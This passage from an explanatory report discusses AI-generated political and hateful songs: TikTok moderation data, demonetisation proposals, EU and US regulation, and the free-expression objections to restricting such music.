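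They followed two songs. "Türke" calls for the killing of people of Turkish descent, but the posts that used it played only the wordless opening, which fans recognize. "Zecken" ("Ticks") describes attacks on immigrants and leftists, and the posts that used it included the lyrics.

| Posts | Still online in early October | Still online in early December |
|---|---|---|
| "Türke" opening with an ambiguous meme (65 posts) | 85% | 75% |
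| "Türke" opening with written hate (38 posts) | 66% | 53% |
| "Zecken", all posts | 89% | 86% |
| "Zecken" with written hate | 65% | 59% |

Geboers and Bösch found that TikTok posts with hateful text disappeared more often than posts whose hate was only in the sound. Moderators and their software may therefore be better at detecting hate in text than in audio, which would help people spread hateful songs. But the researchers could not tell whether TikTok or the users had deleted the posts. One of the two songs, "Zecken", is a remix from 1997, and the researchers don't describe either song as AI-generated, so the study is evidence about audio in general.

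Much less of the jihadist material stayed online. *The TikTok caliphate* tracked more than 300 videos saved between January and July 2024, and only 25 were still accessible in October 2025. The much longer interval between saving and checking explains some of the difference. TikTok may also find it easier to act against organizations that governments have banned than against a rude song with no known owner.

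Copying makes sounds difficult to remove, because people can upload a banned sound again under another name. ISD's *The original sounds of terrorist leaders* describes a speech by an Islamic State spokesman that had more than 99,700 views and whose audio had been used in seven other videos.

Removing every copy would affect people who don't know what they are listening to. Geboers and Bösch mention a sample of 36 accounts that had posted motorbike videos with another far-right sound. Only three were clearly fascist, and most of the others apparently just liked motorbikes.

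### Cutting recommendation and payment

A platform can also leave a song online but stop showing it to strangers. Posts using "Türke" averaged 1,821 plays and posts using "Zecken" 1,457, compared with 73,352 for posts under a far-right hashtag, some of which used popular mainstream songs. Geboers and Bösch suspect that TikTok kept the two songs out of its main feed. If so, this greatly reduced the songs' reach, but so many posts may have stayed up because few people saw and reported them.

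Bergamini, whose organization created the original Amelia, would rather cut off creators' earnings. He wants TikTok, X and Spotify to follow YouTube in refusing to pay for AI-generated political manipulation and hate speech. He also wants Ofcom, the British communications regulator, to be able to suspend repeat offenders' earnings, and a 1% levy on large technology companies' British profits to fund media literacy. As evidence that attention funds extremism, he says Danny Bones moved from political commentary to anti-Muslim posts and pictures of masked men storming Parliament.

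Such a rule might have deterred the maker of the fake R. Kelly song for Traoré, if YouTube had counted the song as manipulation. It would do less about Danny Bones, whose makers sold memberships directly to supporters, or about the Amelia cryptocurrency. It would not deter the volunteer, or a committed racist, if neither was doing it for money.

### European law

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires providers of AI generators to mark their output in a form that software can read. According to the law firm Cooley's guide *EU AI Act* (2026), people and organizations that use AI must disclose deepfakes, and must disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

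The EU AI Act gave generators already on the market until December 2 to start marking their output. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duty covers audio, but the EU was still drafting common technical standards when the deadline passed, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). It is too early to judge how well the duty works. The mark is meant for software to read, so it will help listeners only if platforms detect it and display a label, and it is lost when someone copies a slogan onto a placard.

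The volunteer's song should be marked automatically, because that duty falls on the generator's provider. The disclosure duty probably doesn't apply to her, because it covers content that looks authentic but isn't (Constantin, 2026, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*), and her song about a runway uses an invented voice that imitates nobody. The Act also exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A video of Beyoncé praying for Ibrahim Traoré is a deepfake, but a fan who made it as a hobby could claim this exemption. The claim would be weaker if the fan made it for advertising money.

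The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, requires political ads to carry a label naming their sponsor and the election they concern. It also bars advertisers from using sensitive data, such as ethnicity or political opinions, to target people online. The regulation does not cover opinions that people express in a personal capacity, so it applies to an anthem commissioned by a party but not to one a volunteer makes. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU rather than comply. This probably gives campaigns more reason to rely on unpaid posts by supporters, which are also the easiest to fake.

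### American law

The United States has no federal rule on AI in political ads, as Dale Leal notes, but more than half of the states had passed laws by the end of 2025. Most of these require a disclaimer on deceptive AI portrayals of candidates or ban such portrayals shortly before an election. Texas passed one of the first in 2019, against deepfake videos made to deceive and published within 30 days of an election. Such laws don't cover a song about a runway, and they usually don't cover a song attacking migrants, because neither portrays a candidate.

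Courts have limited even these laws. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement imitating Kamala Harris's voice, challenged two California laws, and a federal judge struck both down in August 2025. The judge held that one, which required large platforms to block or label deceptive election material, conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. The other restricted the material itself, and the judge held that it violated the right to free speech.

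### Answering a song

Opponents can answer a song that no rule forbids, but they risk advertising it. Lopes quotes a 4chan user who called a popular TikTok user's outraged response video "the greatest way to get exposure". In 2024 young Germans on the island of Sylt chanted a xenophobic slogan to the tune of "L'Amour Toujours", an old dance hit. Geboers and Bösch found that news coverage of the chant gave TikTok users a new recording to copy. Bans can also publicize what they target, as YouTube's removal of Explosive Media's channel did.

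The Dutch students who beat the anti-asylum song in the charts largely avoided this problem by asking people to play a different song. But they needed a popular singer, the members of a feminist group and a chart that listeners could influence. Opponents without these might do better to ignore a song that few people have heard, since most generated songs fail on their own.

### Priorities under each view

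If a few organizers can manufacture a movement, fake supporters are a greater concern than generated songs. On this view, a volunteer who generates a song is harmless until she buys a thousand fake fans. Platforms should therefore focus on tracing accounts and publishing who runs them within days, because fake supporters matter most at the start. Suno's ban on fake engagement can't achieve this, because most of the fake fans would be on other companies' sites.

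Someone who doubts that songs do much to mobilize people would leave most of them alone. If grievances and organization come first, a mayor worried about a song against asylum centres should talk to people who live near the proposed site, and the song's opponents should recruit their own friends. This is slow, and some grievances have no acceptable remedy, because some people will object to any asylum seeker living nearby.

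If the main change is that thousands of supporters and fortune-seekers now make the songs, removing them one by one is hopeless. Platforms can influence all the makers at once by changing what they pay for and recommend. Payment rules at least affect people who want money differently from people who believe in the cause, while keeping all AI music out of recommendations would hide sincere supporters' songs along with the rest.

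### The free-expression objection

Some of these rules would keep people from hearing the volunteer even though she has deceived nobody. Political songs are among the speech that most needs protection. Newell, who wants streaming services to label AI music more actively, agrees that nothing is wrong with political music in itself, and mentions Bob Dylan and Sinéad O'Connor. A ban on AI songs would most harm people who can't sing, play or pay for a studio. Geudens (2026), in *Music platforms are betting on human slop*, objects that Spotify's badge, supposedly meant to inform listeners, now helps decide who gets an audience. He argues that services can already punish spam and bad music without asking who or what the artist is.

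Governments can also use powers over music against people they dislike. In October 2026, Russian streaming services blocked a viral AI-generated song at the request of the state communications regulator, according to Meduza's *Russia’s media regulator blocks viral AI-generated song ‘You’re My Scumbag’* (2026). A federal youth agency had demanded restrictions the month before. The maker, DJ Narodnii, had no warning, and said Yandex Music had also removed five remixes. His song was a joke about AI music, but a government can remove a protest song just as easily. Meduza had previously reported on a secret blacklist of musicians that included opponents of the war in Ukraine.

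Some proposals for stopping extremists would also make it easier for governments to punish dissent. Lopes suggests that AI generators verify users' identities so that the police can find people who make terrorist songs. The same records would help the Russian police find whoever generated an antiwar song. A rule against "false information" is similarly dangerous because officials decide what is false.

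Part of this argument has a good answer. A service that declines to recommend or pay for a song has not silenced anyone, since the maker can still share it by link and supporters can still sing it. Streaming services are also free to choose what they promote. A right to sing about politics does not include a right to incite violence, and the people whom hateful songs target also need to be able to speak and live safely. Russia would censor music whatever rules Europe adopted.

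The reply is weaker where a few companies control most of the audience. If they all decline to recommend an unknown singer, that singer can publish freely and still reach almost nobody. The reply works best for rules against cloned voices, hidden sponsors and fake accounts, because these rules don't restrict the volunteer's song and depend on facts that a court can check. They are much easier to defend than a ban on openly AI-made songs.

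Even rules about funding need courts that can refuse a government's demands. Russia's 2012 law on "foreign agents" at first required political organizations with foreign funding to register and identify themselves. The government later extended it to individuals and has applied it to musicians who oppose the war in Ukraine.
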